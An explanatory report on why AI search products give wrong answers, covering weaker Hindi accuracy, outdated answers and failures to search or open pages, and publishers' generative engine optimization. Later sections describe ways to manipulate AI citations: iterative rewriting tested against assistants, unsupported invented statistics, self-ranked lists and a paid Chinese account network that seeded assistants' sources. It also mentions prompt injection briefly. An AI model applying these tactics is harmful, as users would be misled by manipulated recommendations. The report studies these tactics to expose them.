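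The BBC's restrictions on crawlers also affect the comparison between models. Grok 4 cited the BBC for 28.5% of its answers and Claude never did, which may reflect how each company treats sites that refuse its crawler. Claude still scored 90.4%, so other outlets usually had the same facts. But if only one outlet covers a local story and it refuses a product's crawler, a query about that story can become a data void for that product alone.

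### Why did the chatbots do worse in Hindi?

All six chatbots had their lowest score in Hindi, averaging 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other BBC services. Part of the gap is due to subject matter, because BBC Hindi carries more local, transport and education stories, and chatbots do worse on these subjects in other languages too. A smaller gap remained when comparing stories on the same subject.

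The best evidence that search is responsible for much of the rest comes from comparing GPT-5's accuracy with and without it. Without search, GPT-5 correctly answered about 60% of the Hindi questions and about 58% of the US and Canada questions, which were in English. With search, it answered 75% correctly in Hindi and 89% in English, so search helped only about half as much in Hindi.

Suzgun and colleagues suspect that Hindi questions often lead the chatbots to English pages with different details. For example, BBC Hindi reported that 7% of the world's merchant seafarers are Indian, while English-language maritime reports give 10% to 12%, and GPT-5 answered 10%. The chatbots also cited English Wikipedia more than any other site for Hindi questions, ahead of every Hindi news outlet.

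Reliance on English sources can't by itself explain why the chatbots did so much worse in Hindi, so the citation counts are weaker evidence than they first appear. English Wikipedia supplied only 3.1% of the citations for Hindi questions, and Aaj Tak, the most cited Hindi-language outlet, supplied 2.2%. For Russian questions, English Wikipedia and the Guardian together supplied 5.4% and the most cited Russian outlet supplied 2.2%, yet the chatbots averaged 89.9%.

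The researchers list several possible causes. There may be more English coverage of the events, the models may have learned mostly from English text, the search engines may rank English pages higher, or the models may word their queries badly. All the queries also came from servers in the United States, which may have moved English pages higher in the results. The study shows that search works less well for Hindi news, but it can't show which of these causes matters most.

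### Can language alone hide a page?

In a live test, a Hindi page might be missing because nobody wrote it, the index lacks it, or the search failed to match it. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, isolated the matching problem by keeping 830 difficult questions in English and using a language model to translate the documents that contained the evidence. The right pages were always in the collection, and only their language changed.

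With the best search tool, accuracy fell by 16 to 23 points when the evidence was in a mix of 12 languages, including English. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest agent, fell from 64.7% to 48.8%. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 38.1% to 14.6% when it had to search, but only from 94.7% to 89.5% when the researchers gave it all the evidence. So it could read most of the translated pages well enough to answer, but it often couldn't find them.

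Better sources can also be missing because the web has less material in some languages. *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (2026) searched the web for medical evidence and retrieved visibly less in less-resourced languages.

Agents that search in more than one language can still miss the languages they need. *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 puzzles that require searching in at least two languages. In one, the agent has to search for a church by its French name and a person by their Serbian name, because no other names are usable. Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the ten models, with 69.7%. In 37.8% of the errors, the agent reached some of the necessary languages but not all, and in 22.2% it switched to the wrong language. It stayed in the question's language or fell back on English in only 5.8%.

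These puzzles can't be solved from English pages alone, so an agent has a reason to keep looking. But an English page gives a plausible answer to the seafarer question, so the agent has no obvious reason to search in Hindi.

### When the question itself contains a mistake

A mistake in a question can also keep the right page out of the search results, because the model searches for what the user described. Suzgun and colleagues tested this by changing one detail in questions about US and Canadian news. One question said that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name. The man who had died was his father, the civil rights leader. GPT-5 gave the son's name and cited the son's Wikipedia page, which was accurate but about the wrong person.

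Four chatbots each answered 100 altered questions over four days. They scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same days. The altered questions had six options, so a chatbot guessing at random would score about 17%.

| Model | Pointed out the false detail | Chose the correct option |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
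| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Grok 4 often chose the correct option without mentioning the mistake, while Claude usually noticed the mistake but often chose a wrong option anyway. The scoring may make this look worse than it is. The correct option for the Jackson question was "none of the above", so a chatbot that explained the mix-up and gave the father's birth name would have been marked wrong, even though a user might have found that answer the most helpful. The researchers also designed the false details to be subtle, so the scores don't measure how often ordinary slips mislead a chatbot.

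## Why do models give outdated answers when a current page is available?

In August 2026, researchers at Imperial College London asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model searched the web once, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes. It linked to an old article on PayPal's own website, but Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on 1 March.

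*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) uses the ferry fare to introduce its study of outdated answers. Such answers have at least three causes. A model might say the fare is £12 because it never searched, because its search returned an old travel guide, or because it retrieved the new fare of £15 and still gave the old one. The user sees the same wrong answer each time, but each cause needs a different remedy.

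Most answers are current, even on facts that changed recently. With its own web search, Luna correctly answered 93.5% of direct questions about such facts. Models do worse when the question doesn't hint at a change or when it suggests the old answer.

### When the model doesn't search

US forces attacked Caracas on 3 January 2026 and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 am Eastern time, Wired asked the free default versions of several chatbots about it, according to the extract in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied it and suggested that any reports of it came from misinformation. Wired said this was expected because the training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024.

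The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research group at Columbia University, disputed that explanation in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). On 5 January it asked ChatGPT the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. Companies use automatic routing to decide which questions need a search, and they don't disclose how it works. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center took this to mean that the system then used less computing power on the answer, which may have left it relying on old data.

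The training cutoff alone can't explain ChatGPT's denial, because the chatbot could search the web. The Tow Center's test is weaker evidence of what went wrong on the first morning, because much more coverage existed when the test was run two days later. The AI critic Gary Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google did not make the mistake, so some coverage must have been available at the time. Still, an outsider can't tell whether ChatGPT skipped the search or searched and found nothing useful.

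In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic reports asking its models more than 600 questions about the US midterm elections, such as who was running. Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web on 92% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 95%. Anthropic's example questions all mention the 2026 midterms, which makes the need for recent information fairly obvious.

Many requests give no such hint. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a five-day itinerary for Normandy. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the Bayeux Tapestry Museum, which is closed until October 2027. When the user asked about the museum by name, the same model found that it was closed and suggested alternatives.

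To measure this gap, the researchers collected deaths and departures from office that happened after the models' training cutoffs, and wrote a direct and an indirect question about each. For the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March 2026, the direct question was whether he was alive. The indirect question was which veteran British computer scientists could write a foreword to a new book, so an answer that recommended Hoare was wrong.

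The researchers tested eight leading models at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. At high effort, nearly every model answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly. With the models' own search tools, accuracy on the indirect questions was a median of 27.5 points lower at high effort and 40.5 points lower at low effort. For people who had left office, the median drops were 15.0 and 18.7 points, perhaps because models treat officeholders as likely to change.

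The models also ran with a shared search tool, which made every query visible. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort level, more than 75% of the failures on questions about deaths occurred because the model never checked whether the person was still alive. Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search for 23% of these questions at high effort, and GPT-5.4 ran none for 58.5% at low effort. At high effort, GPT-5.4 searched 97.5% of the time and did better than every other model.

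The test overstates how often ordinary recommendations go wrong, because the researchers kept an indirect question only if the model, with search turned off, named the disqualified person every time they asked. But it shows that a model can be good at finding a change and still not search for one. A request for a Stane Island itinerary with a budget might produce the £12 fare in the same way, because the user never asked whether the fare had changed.

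### Answering from snippets

The PayPal case is different because Luna did search. Walters and colleagues studied how models use search results when their memory is out of date. They assembled 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported for any of the models. The facts covered US drug labels (62), company revenues and stock listings (52), athletes' clubs (47), deaths (43), senior company officers (13) and the classification of chemicals as carcinogens (8).

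They asked about each fact in several ways. Some questions were open, such as "Which club does Bernardo Silva play for?" Others stated either the old answer or the new one and asked whether it was accurate. Some prompts listed several facts about a person and asked the model to find the outdated one. Every prompt gave the date, and most let the model reply that it could not verify the answer.

Luna first answered with OpenAI's own search tool. The researchers then gave Luna and six open-weight configurations a frozen list of ten Brave Search results per fact, so that every model saw the same titles, addresses and snippets. For 62 of the 223 facts in this part, the page with the current answer was not in the top ten, so the researchers inserted it, which meant a model could always reach a current page.

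| Model | Open questions right | Claim checks right | Opened no page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, own search | 93.5% | 97.5% | 53.6% |
| Luna, frozen list | 91.8% | 89.6% | 9.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.4% | 93.8% | 13.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 93.1% | 2.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% | 92.4% | 7.9% |
| gemma-4-31b | 92.0% | 77.2% | 64.6% |
| gemma-4-31b, reasoning on | 89.6% | 77.5% | 56.5% |
| qwen3-8b | 85.8% | 85.4% | 76.0% |

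The accuracy figures leave out abstentions. Without search, the models judged only 46% to 58% of the claims correctly, so search helped all of them a great deal.

With its own search tool, Luna searched in all 1,747 episodes (an episode is one run of one prompt) but opened no page in 53.6% of them. With the frozen list, it opened no page in only 9.9% of episodes. How often a model reads pages therefore depends on the search tool as well as the model.

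The researchers chose Luna for its low cost. It is the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 models, so stronger models may do better. But the prompts may have made Luna look more careful than it is in ordinary conversation. Most of them required a final line with a fixed verdict, and in a separate check without search, adding that line reduced Luna's endorsements of false claims by 17.5 points.

In the pooled frozen-list runs of all seven configurations, models gave outdated answers in 6.4% of episodes where they read only snippets (87 of 1,366) and in 1.3% of episodes where they opened a page and cited it (8 of 632).

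This gap is only an association, because the models chose when to open a page. The snippet-only episodes come disproportionately from certain models, including qwen3-8b, the smallest one tested, which might have made more mistakes anyway. They also include many of the harder cases. On questions about athletes' clubs, the open-weight models gave an outdated answer in 53 of 262 snippet-only episodes. Those 53 are most of the 87 outdated snippet-only answers. Without those 262 episodes, the snippet-only rate would be about 3%.

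Comparisons between models are also inconclusive. On open questions, gemma-4-31b was about as accurate as gpt-oss-120b, although it skipped the pages in 65% of episodes, compared with only 3% for gpt-oss-120b. On claim checks, however, the three configurations that relied most on snippets had the three lowest scores. Half of those checks state the old value, and a snippet from an old page can seem to confirm it.

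Search snippets often contained outdated information. Among the 47 sports facts, the snippets included the new club for 34 and the old club for 33, so a model often had to choose between them. For deaths, 39 of 43 lists of search results had a snippet that reported the death, but 23 had one that described the person as living. For drug labels, the snippets included the new wording for only 5 of 62 facts and never included the old wording, so a model nearly always had to open the page to find the answer.

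The second cause of outdated answers is that the search returns an old page. The model's own query can make this more likely. In the PayPal case, Luna restricted its search to paypal.com and included Chriss's name, which favours pages from when Chriss ran the company.

Some questions also seem to be hard for every model. On prompts where Luna had given an outdated answer with its own search, the models gave one in 12 of 93 frozen-list runs (13%), compared with 61 of 1,215 (5%) on prompts that Luna had passed.

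For open questions that asked for sources, the researchers checked the pages each answer cited. The cited page contradicted 27 of 33 outdated answers, compared with 6 of 694 current ones. A user who clicked the link in an outdated answer would often have found the mistake. In these cases, the model cited the right page and still gave the old answer, which is the third cause.

### When the model has the current page

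Walters and colleagues tested whether access to the page makes the difference by giving three models the same 50 claims about athletes who had changed clubs. Each claim named the old club, so the correct verdict was always "inaccurate". The models judged the claims with no evidence, with the ten search results, and with the athlete's current Wikipedia page in the prompt. The table shows how often each model endorsed the outdated claim. The totals vary because the models sometimes returned empty replies.

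| Evidence | gemma-4-31b | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Search results, with the option to open pages | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| Current page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

This is stronger evidence than the pooled rates because the model and the claims stay the same and the researchers decide whether the model sees the page. Gemma-4-31b opened no page in any of its 14 failures, and it made no errors when the page was in its prompt. However, putting the page in the prompt also means the model doesn't have to choose among ten results, some with outdated snippets. The test therefore shows that giving the model the right page works, but not how much of the benefit would come from opening more pages.

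The results for qwen3-8b suggest that search can also introduce outdated answers. The model endorsed an old club in only 1 of 50 claims when it had no evidence, but in 16 of 49 when it had search results. Old snippets can explain that increase more easily than the model's memory can.

Even with the current page in the prompt, qwen3-8b endorsed 8 of 49 outdated claims. To find out why, the researchers examined the internal computations of three open-weight models. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts the scores that eventually determine the next word. A method called the logit lens converts a middle layer's state into word scores, as if the model had to answer at that point. The researchers applied it at every layer to track how the scores for the old club and the new club changed.

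One example was the footballer Anthony Gordon, who had moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona. The prompt began with a list of statements presented as the model's knowledge about Gordon, including that he played for Newcastle. It ended just before the name of his club, for the model to fill in. The researchers ran this prompt with and without Gordon's current Wikipedia page. In one of the last layers of qwen3-8b, adding the page raised Barcelona's score by 15.6 and lowered Newcastle's by 6.0, and the model answered Barcelona. gpt-oss-20b still answered Newcastle when given the same prompt.

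When a model stuck with the old club, the page had usually still had some effect. In qwen3-8b and gpt-oss-20b, the new club typically moved ahead partway through the upper layers, and then the old club overtook it in the last few. The page strengthened the new answer but did not weaken the old one enough. In gemma-4-31b, the old club took the lead first and kept it.

These measurements describe the failure but don't prove its cause, because the researchers did not alter the layers to see whether the answer changed. The prompt also presented the old club as something the model already knew, so memory was not the only thing favouring that answer. This may matter a lot, since gpt-oss-20b repeated the old club in 34 of the 57 cases analysed here but endorsed only 1 of 50 outdated claims when the prompt included the page and asked whether the claim was accurate.

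*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) provides more direct evidence about memory alone, using questions to four open-weight models about who holds a position. Sometimes a model had learned both the old and the new officeholder in training but answered with the old one. Starting the prompt with a date recovered the newer answer in 61% to 81% of these cases. Intervening in a single upper layer flipped the answer in 72% to 85% of them, so activity in the upper layers affects which answer the model gives. But these tests involved no retrieved pages, and adding a date is not a complete remedy, since every prompt in the study by Walters and colleagues included one.

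Repeating the question may help a little. In a long search, the model reads the user's question before everything it retrieves. Walters and colleagues reran 157 prompts in which a model had failed to find the outdated line in a list of facts, this time restating the full prompt after each opened page. The models got 41 of them right, though they might have gotten a few right on a second attempt anyway.

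### Outdated voting rules

Voting rules change often, and a voter who follows an old one can miss a deadline. In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, tested six models with web search switched on (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). The researchers asked 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, and compared the answers with official information.

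In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were incomplete, 6% outdated and 6% wrong in other ways. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the most trouble with dates. About 20% of its English answers relied on past elections, which would account for roughly half of all the outdated English answers.

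In Arizona, election officials contact voters whose signature on a mail ballot doesn't match their records, and the voters have a few days to confirm the signature. For federal elections, the deadline used to be five business days after Election Day, but a temporary law changed it to five calendar days for 2024 to 2026. Every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old deadline. In November 2026, a voter who relied on it would have thought they had until Tuesday the 10th, when they only had until Sunday the 8th.

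When nearly all models make the same mistake, the cause is more likely to be the available pages than any one model. The researchers suggest that up-to-date information about the Arizona rule was hard to find. Government websites supplied 60% of all citations, but official pages can be out of date. The researchers advise election offices to look for old pages and PDFs that are still online. In Ohio, by contrast, accuracy ranged from 30% to 83% depending on the model, which suggests that the models' own abilities mattered more there.

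The models also missed rules the user hadn't asked about, much as they missed deaths and closures in *BlindToChange*. Utah asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number, but officials can still count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, only nine mentioned the number, and four of those explained the signature check.

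Models with search switched on didn't necessarily use it. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and the researchers think the models probably hadn't searched before giving those answers.

These error rates are probably higher than a typical voter would see. The researchers chose the states partly because their rules had changed recently. They also reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards of the consumer products. They asked each question once per model and language, so small differences between models mean little.

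*AI and Elections* (2026), a study of consumer products by States United, a US group that works on election issues, found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google AI's in September and October 2025. It found none in January and February 2026. The improvement is hard to measure precisely because the second round covered three states instead of six. Partway through that round, Google also began to answer many election questions with only a list of links, which leaves little room for a factual error.

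The two studies also counted errors differently. States United recorded an incomplete answer as accurate if every fact in it was correct. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, most often in Arizona, where candidates were still filing. Some of those answers may have been out of date.

AI companies have responded by connecting their chatbots to a maintained source of voting information. OpenAI said in a 20 October update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now uses data from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles voting rules with state and local officials and monitors them for changes. The News International reported in *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) that Anthropic had announced a similar connection for Claude the same month. Many people stood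 to benefit, since more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

The June test took place before these connections went live, so it didn't measure how well they work. A maintained database removes the need to choose between old and new web pages, but only for the subjects it covers. De la Fuente and colleagues point out that such partnerships focus on major national elections. The answer to a question about a local election may still depend on whichever page the search returns.

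## Can publishers write pages that AI search prefers to cite?

Publishers can make AI answers more likely to cite their pages, sometimes through changes that don't make the pages more accurate. In one large experiment, every model tested strongly preferred a product review dated 2026 to the same review dated 2019. In China, researchers found a network of accounts that publishes "best product" lists for paying clients. All nine AI assistants they tested cited its articles.

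### From clicks to citations

The main difference between SEO and GEO is that SEO aims to bring visitors to a publisher's page, while GEO succeeds if the answer repeats the page's claims, even if nobody clicks. If an answer recommends a hotel on Stane Island by name, the hotel may get a booking from someone who never opened its website.

*Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (Kumar, 2026) describes GEO as built on good SEO, since AI systems mostly read the pages that companies already publish for search. Kumar works for Ranqo, which sells a service that tracks how often AI answers mention a brand.

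Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues introduced the term GEO in *GEO* (2023), which they presented at a conference in 2024. They built a simple answer engine that gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for a question and had it write an answer with citations. They then picked one of the five at random, had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, and measured how much of the answer cited it. Their main measure counted the words in sentences that cited the page, giving more weight to sentences near the top of the answer.

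An unchanged page scored 19.3 out of 100, close to an equal share among five pages. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2, and this 41% gain is the paper's headline result. Adding statistics raised it to 25.2. Keyword stuffing, an old SEO trick of repeating words from the query, lowered it to 17.7.

These figures are now mostly of historical interest because GPT-3.5 is long out of date and the rewritten page always kept its place among the five results. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) tested similar methods across six subject areas and found them largely ineffective. Moving a page up the list of retrieved results had a much larger effect.

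### Which changes make a difference?

Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, tested 18 factors one at a time. They started with 100 product reviews from 50 categories and replaced the names of brands, models and publishers with invented ones, so that familiar names couldn't influence a model. GPT-4o then wrote 80 pairs of pages for each factor. The pages in each pair were nearly the same length and differed only in that factor.

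The researchers gave each model a question and a search result containing only the two pages, then recorded which page the answer cited first. They worded each question in three ways, showed the pages in both orders and ran every combination five times. Each pair therefore produced 30 trials per model, or 15 when page order was the factor being tested, for a total of 252,000 trials across the six models.

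One pair of pages described a vacuum cleaner renamed the CleanBot Aroma Pro X3. The confident page said it "delivers exceptional cleaning with 30,000 Pa suction", while the hedged page said it "might possibly deliver cleaning" with suction of around that figure. Across the 80 such pairs, the odds that GPT-5.2 cited the confident page first were 4.75 to 1, or about 83% of the time for a typical pair. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the odds were 599 to 1. Neither sentence gives a source for the suction figure. If the reviewer never measured it, the hedged sentence is more honest.

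The table gives the odds in favour of the first page in each pairing. The last column shows how many of the six models had a statistically significant preference.

| Pairing | Lowest odds | Highest odds | Models with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| On topic, or off topic | 221 | over 10,000 | All six |
| First in the list, or second | 1,795 | over 10,000 | All six |
| Dated 2026, or 2019 | 14.4 | over 10,000 | All six |
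| Gives a price, or doesn't | 6.3 | over 10,000 | All six |
| Gives specifications, or doesn't | 8.6 | over 10,000 | Four or more |
| Deep coverage, or shallow | 4.0 | over 10,000 | Four or more |
| Contains the query's key terms, or lacks them | 6.0 | 40 | Four or more |
| Confident, or hedged | 2.7 | 754 | Four or more |
| Supports its claims with evidence, or doesn't | 2.1 | over 10,000 | Four or more |
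| Consistent, or self-contradictory | 1.7 | 4.1 | Four or more |
| Compares products, or doesn't | 1.6 | 7.5 | Four or more |
| Strong ratings and reviews, or weak | 2.1 | over 10,000 | Three or fewer |
| Strong case for the product, or weak | 1.5 | 7.2 | Three or fewer |
| Neutral, or overly promotional | 1.3 | 362 | Three or fewer |
| Dated 2026, or undated | 1.2 | 13 | Three or fewer |
| Undated, or dated 2019 | 1.3 | 2.3 | Three or fewer |
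| Related facts together, or scattered | 1.1 | 3.9 | Three or fewer |
| Divided into sections, or dense | 0.8 | 1.7 | Three or fewer |

Odds above 10,000 just mean that one page won almost every time. List position probably had such a large effect because 86% of answers cited only one page. When two pages are equally good, the first one gets the only citation.

Layout made no consistent difference, and the models didn't reliably prefer a neutral review to a sales pitch. Self-contradiction hurt a page's chances less than an old date did. For a typical pair, a self-contradictory page came first 20% to 36% of the time, depending on the model, while a page dated 2019 came ahead of an otherwise identical page dated 2026 less than 7% of the time.

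The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of small cues. If two pages contain identical facts, a model can only choose between them by date, whereas real search results differ in many ways at once. The researchers work at Sprinklr, a marketing software company where teams have tried a checklist based on the findings.

### Do AI answers cite newer pages?

AI products tend to cite newer pages than those returned by Google's ordinary search. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 100 queries asking for product rankings in each of two fields and checked the dates on the pages.

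| System | Median age, electronics | Median age, cars |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62 days | 148 days |
| GPT-4o | 80 days | 162 days |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 90 days | 217 days |
| Google Search | 130 days | 493 days |

The comparison is rough because the researchers could find a date on only 44% of Google's car pages. They also had to rely on dates shown on the page or in its code, which a publisher can change without updating anything else.

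The AI products also cited different kinds of sites than Google did. On 300 queries about consumer electronics, social media and forums supplied 34% of Google's results, but only 8% of GPT-4o's citations and 1% of Claude's. Independent media and review sites supplied 41% of Google's results and 46% to 65% of the AI products' citations. When the user wanted to buy something, 52% to 68% of the AI citations went to companies' own sites. Those sites are a reasonable source for a price or a ferry fare, which the seller knows best, but less so for advice on what to buy.

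### Can rewriting alone move a product up?

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, invented 80 brands and published six web pages for each, an original and five versions rewritten with different GEO methods. All six described a product with the same specifications, at prices within 0.2% of a base price. The researchers gave the six addresses to ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini 3.6 and Grok and asked each to rank the products.

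A method called CORE repeatedly has a model rank a page against its competitors, then revises the text to move it up. Versions rewritten with CORE came first for 76% of brands on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini, while the originals came first for 10% or fewer. If the wording made no difference, each version would come first about 17% of the time. CORE's last revisions used ChatGPT's own rankings, which may have inflated the result for ChatGPT.

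Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly instead of opening web pages, did not share this preference. It put the original first for 45% of brands and gave CORE the worst average rank. The order of the links also had a large effect. At equal prices, CORE came first on Gemini for 83% of brands when the links were in random order, but for only 24% and 29% in two fixed orders.

Another method adds statistics, as Aggarwal and colleagues had suggested. Its instructions allow hypothetical figures, and an automated check found unsupported numbers, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention", in all 80 product descriptions it produced. These descriptions still ranked higher than the originals, with an average place of 3.2 to 3.8 out of six, compared with 4.9 to 5.8.

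CORE rarely needed to invent numbers, since the check flagged only one of its 80 descriptions. But the check didn't cover other kinds of claims, and all five methods also rewrote the customer reviews, which an honest seller can't do. Rewriting only the seller's own text might therefore achieve less.

### Lists that put their publisher first

An article on "the best waterproof shoes for 2026" has many of the features that models favour. It matches the user's question, looks recent and compares products. A shoe company that writes such an article can also choose the winner. According to Futurism, Harpreet Chatha, who runs an SEO consultancy, told the BBC that companies can rank their own brand first and put other brands in places two to six.

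Most estimates of how often this works come from companies that sell SEO or GEO services. Kumar found that ranked "best of" lists of all kinds received about 21% of the citations in more than 100,000 AI answers. Peec AI looked at 232,000 citations of software lists between December 2025 and February 2026 and found that about 11% were to lists whose publisher ranked its own product first. The share was 3.6% for ChatGPT and just over 10% for both Perplexity and Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-style version of its search.

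It is unclear whether the tactic is fading. Peec AI saw no decline over its 12 weeks, but Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* reports a 30% fall in one month, based on more than 2 million citations. The two companies tracked different questions, so both findings could be right.

A citation also doesn't guarantee a recommendation. *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* (Ray, 2026) found that Google's AI products may cite a small company's list and then recommend the competitors on that list.

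The Chinese network is the best-documented case. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a service that posts promotional articles for clients on Bilibili, Baijiahao and 360kuai, three platforms that host articles by users. The researchers paid for articles, started from two accounts that posted them, and searched for the names of other clients. They added an account to the network if it showed signs of coordination, such as promoting the same client within a day of at least two other accounts.

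They analysed 1,985 accounts, which had posted an estimated 466,357 promotional articles. The total is an estimate because software labelled most of the articles. A human checker agreed with its labels for 89% of a sample. On the main Bilibili accounts, ranked lists grew from 16% of promotional articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025. The accounts presented themselves as news outlets or experts, but the median Bilibili account had nine followers, so few people were likely to find the articles except through search.

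One client made road bikes. Since June 2024 the network had published 1,185 articles naming the brand. Many described the market as "one king and four queens", with the client as king. When the researchers asked Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, to rank road-bike brands, it repeated this hierarchy in two of three runs. Of the 98 references behind its answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles.

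In October 2026 the researchers put ten such questions to nine Chinese and American assistants. Network accounts had written 4.5% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. Counting copies on other sites and every page that names the client raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages are genuine coverage. In a second test, which covered 14 clients and eight assistants, 52% of answers named the client, compared with 68% that named a leading brand in the same category.

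These figures describe only the topics that the network targets, because the researchers based their questions on the titles of its articles. They also don't show how often the assistants would have named the clients without the campaign. Kumar found niche brands in only 11% of relevant answers, which suggests that 52% is high, but Kumar tested different brands and mostly different assistants.

### Does GEO help readers?

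Much GEO advice is advice to write clearly. Microsoft rewrote its guidelines for Bing in February 2026 to cover AI answers. According to Search Engine Journal, the new guidelines recommend stating facts directly, using consistent names, keeping each page to one topic and putting the essential information near the top. The ferry company could rename its "Tariffs" page "Stane Island ferry fares" and open it with the £15 return fare and the date it took effect. Passengers would find the fare more easily, and the correct page would compete better with the travel guides.

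However, the publisher of a travel guide that still lists the old £12 fare can make the same changes: add a new date, state the fare with confidence and use the words people search for. None of the 18 factors in *What Gets Cited* measures whether a page is true. The closest are evidence and consistency, and both had less effect than the date in at least five of the six models.

GEO is therefore most useful to readers when the publisher knows the answer and has little reason to distort it, as with a company's own opening hours. It is riskiest when the publisher sells one of the products being compared, and those publishers have the most reason to pay for it. Bad advice about health products or financial services can do real harm, and these made up 17% and 14% of the Chinese network's promotions for lesser-known clients.

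### What do search companies prohibit?

Google's definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reported the change on 15 May, and Google described it as a clarification. Most of the practices on Google's list are older SEO tricks, including:

- hiding text from human visitors, for example in white letters on a white background
- showing search engines a different page from the one people see
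- filling pages with keywords
- buying links to improve a page's ranking
- producing many pages mainly to influence rankings, with or without AI

Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

The rules don't mention lists in which a company ranks itself first. One such list doesn't clearly break any of them, but hundreds of generated lists could count as mass production, and posts from a network of accounts could count as user-generated spam. Much depends on the publisher's purpose, which is hard to judge from one page.

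Bing's guidelines explicitly accept generative engine optimization (GEO) but prohibit language engineered to trigger citations. They also ban prompt injection, which means placing instructions on a page to interfere with the language model that reads it. The distinction between clear writing and engineered language is blurry, since Bing also advises publishers on how to get cited.

Chinese law requires advertisers to make their ads identifiable as advertising. In 2026 the country's internet regulator also named malicious marketing through GEO as a form of AI data poisoning.

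Enforcement is difficult because each paid article looks like an ordinary one. Tang and colleagues conclude that filters based on the text alone are not enough, and that platforms need to look for accounts that act together. In their October test, five months after Google's change, AI Overviews and AI Mode were among the assistants that cited the network's articles.

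## How many of the cited pages were written by AI?

In a 2026 audit of four AI search products, about one in six cited pages was AI-written. The share ranged from 7% for ChatGPT to 28% for Microsoft's Copilot. Across the English-language web, the share is closer to a third, so these products cite AI-written pages less often than they would if they picked pages at random. No one yet knows how often these pages make an answer wrong.

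### What the audit found

For *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their ordinary websites. The 175 questions on politics and 257 on health came from a public collection of questions that people had asked AI search tools in spring 2025. One health question was whether children should get their second measles vaccine early during an outbreak. The 280 questions on the environment came from users of a climate chatbot in 2023.

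The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers retrieved the text of 19,154 of them and ran it through Pangram, a commercial detector that judges from the wording whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram rated 3,056 pages, or 16%, as likely or highly likely to be AI-written. The researchers left out another 283 pages that it rated only "possibly AI".

| Product | AI-written share of cited pages | AI-written pages cited | AI-written pages per question |
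|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% | 1,614 | 2.3 |
| Gemini | 14.7% | 782 | 1.1 |
| Perplexity | 9.4% | 472 | 0.7 |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% | 765 | 1.1 |

AI-written pages made up half as large a share of ChatGPT's citations as of Gemini's, but ChatGPT cited about 15 pages per answer, so both cited the same number of AI-written pages per question.

AI-written pages made up 16.3% of those cited on health, 13.3% on the environment and 11.0% on politics. Copilot did worst on health, where about 32% of the pages it cited were AI-written. ChatGPT did best on politics, at about 5%. The figures for products and topics are shares of all cited pages, including those the researchers couldn't read, so they are somewhat low compared with the overall 16%.

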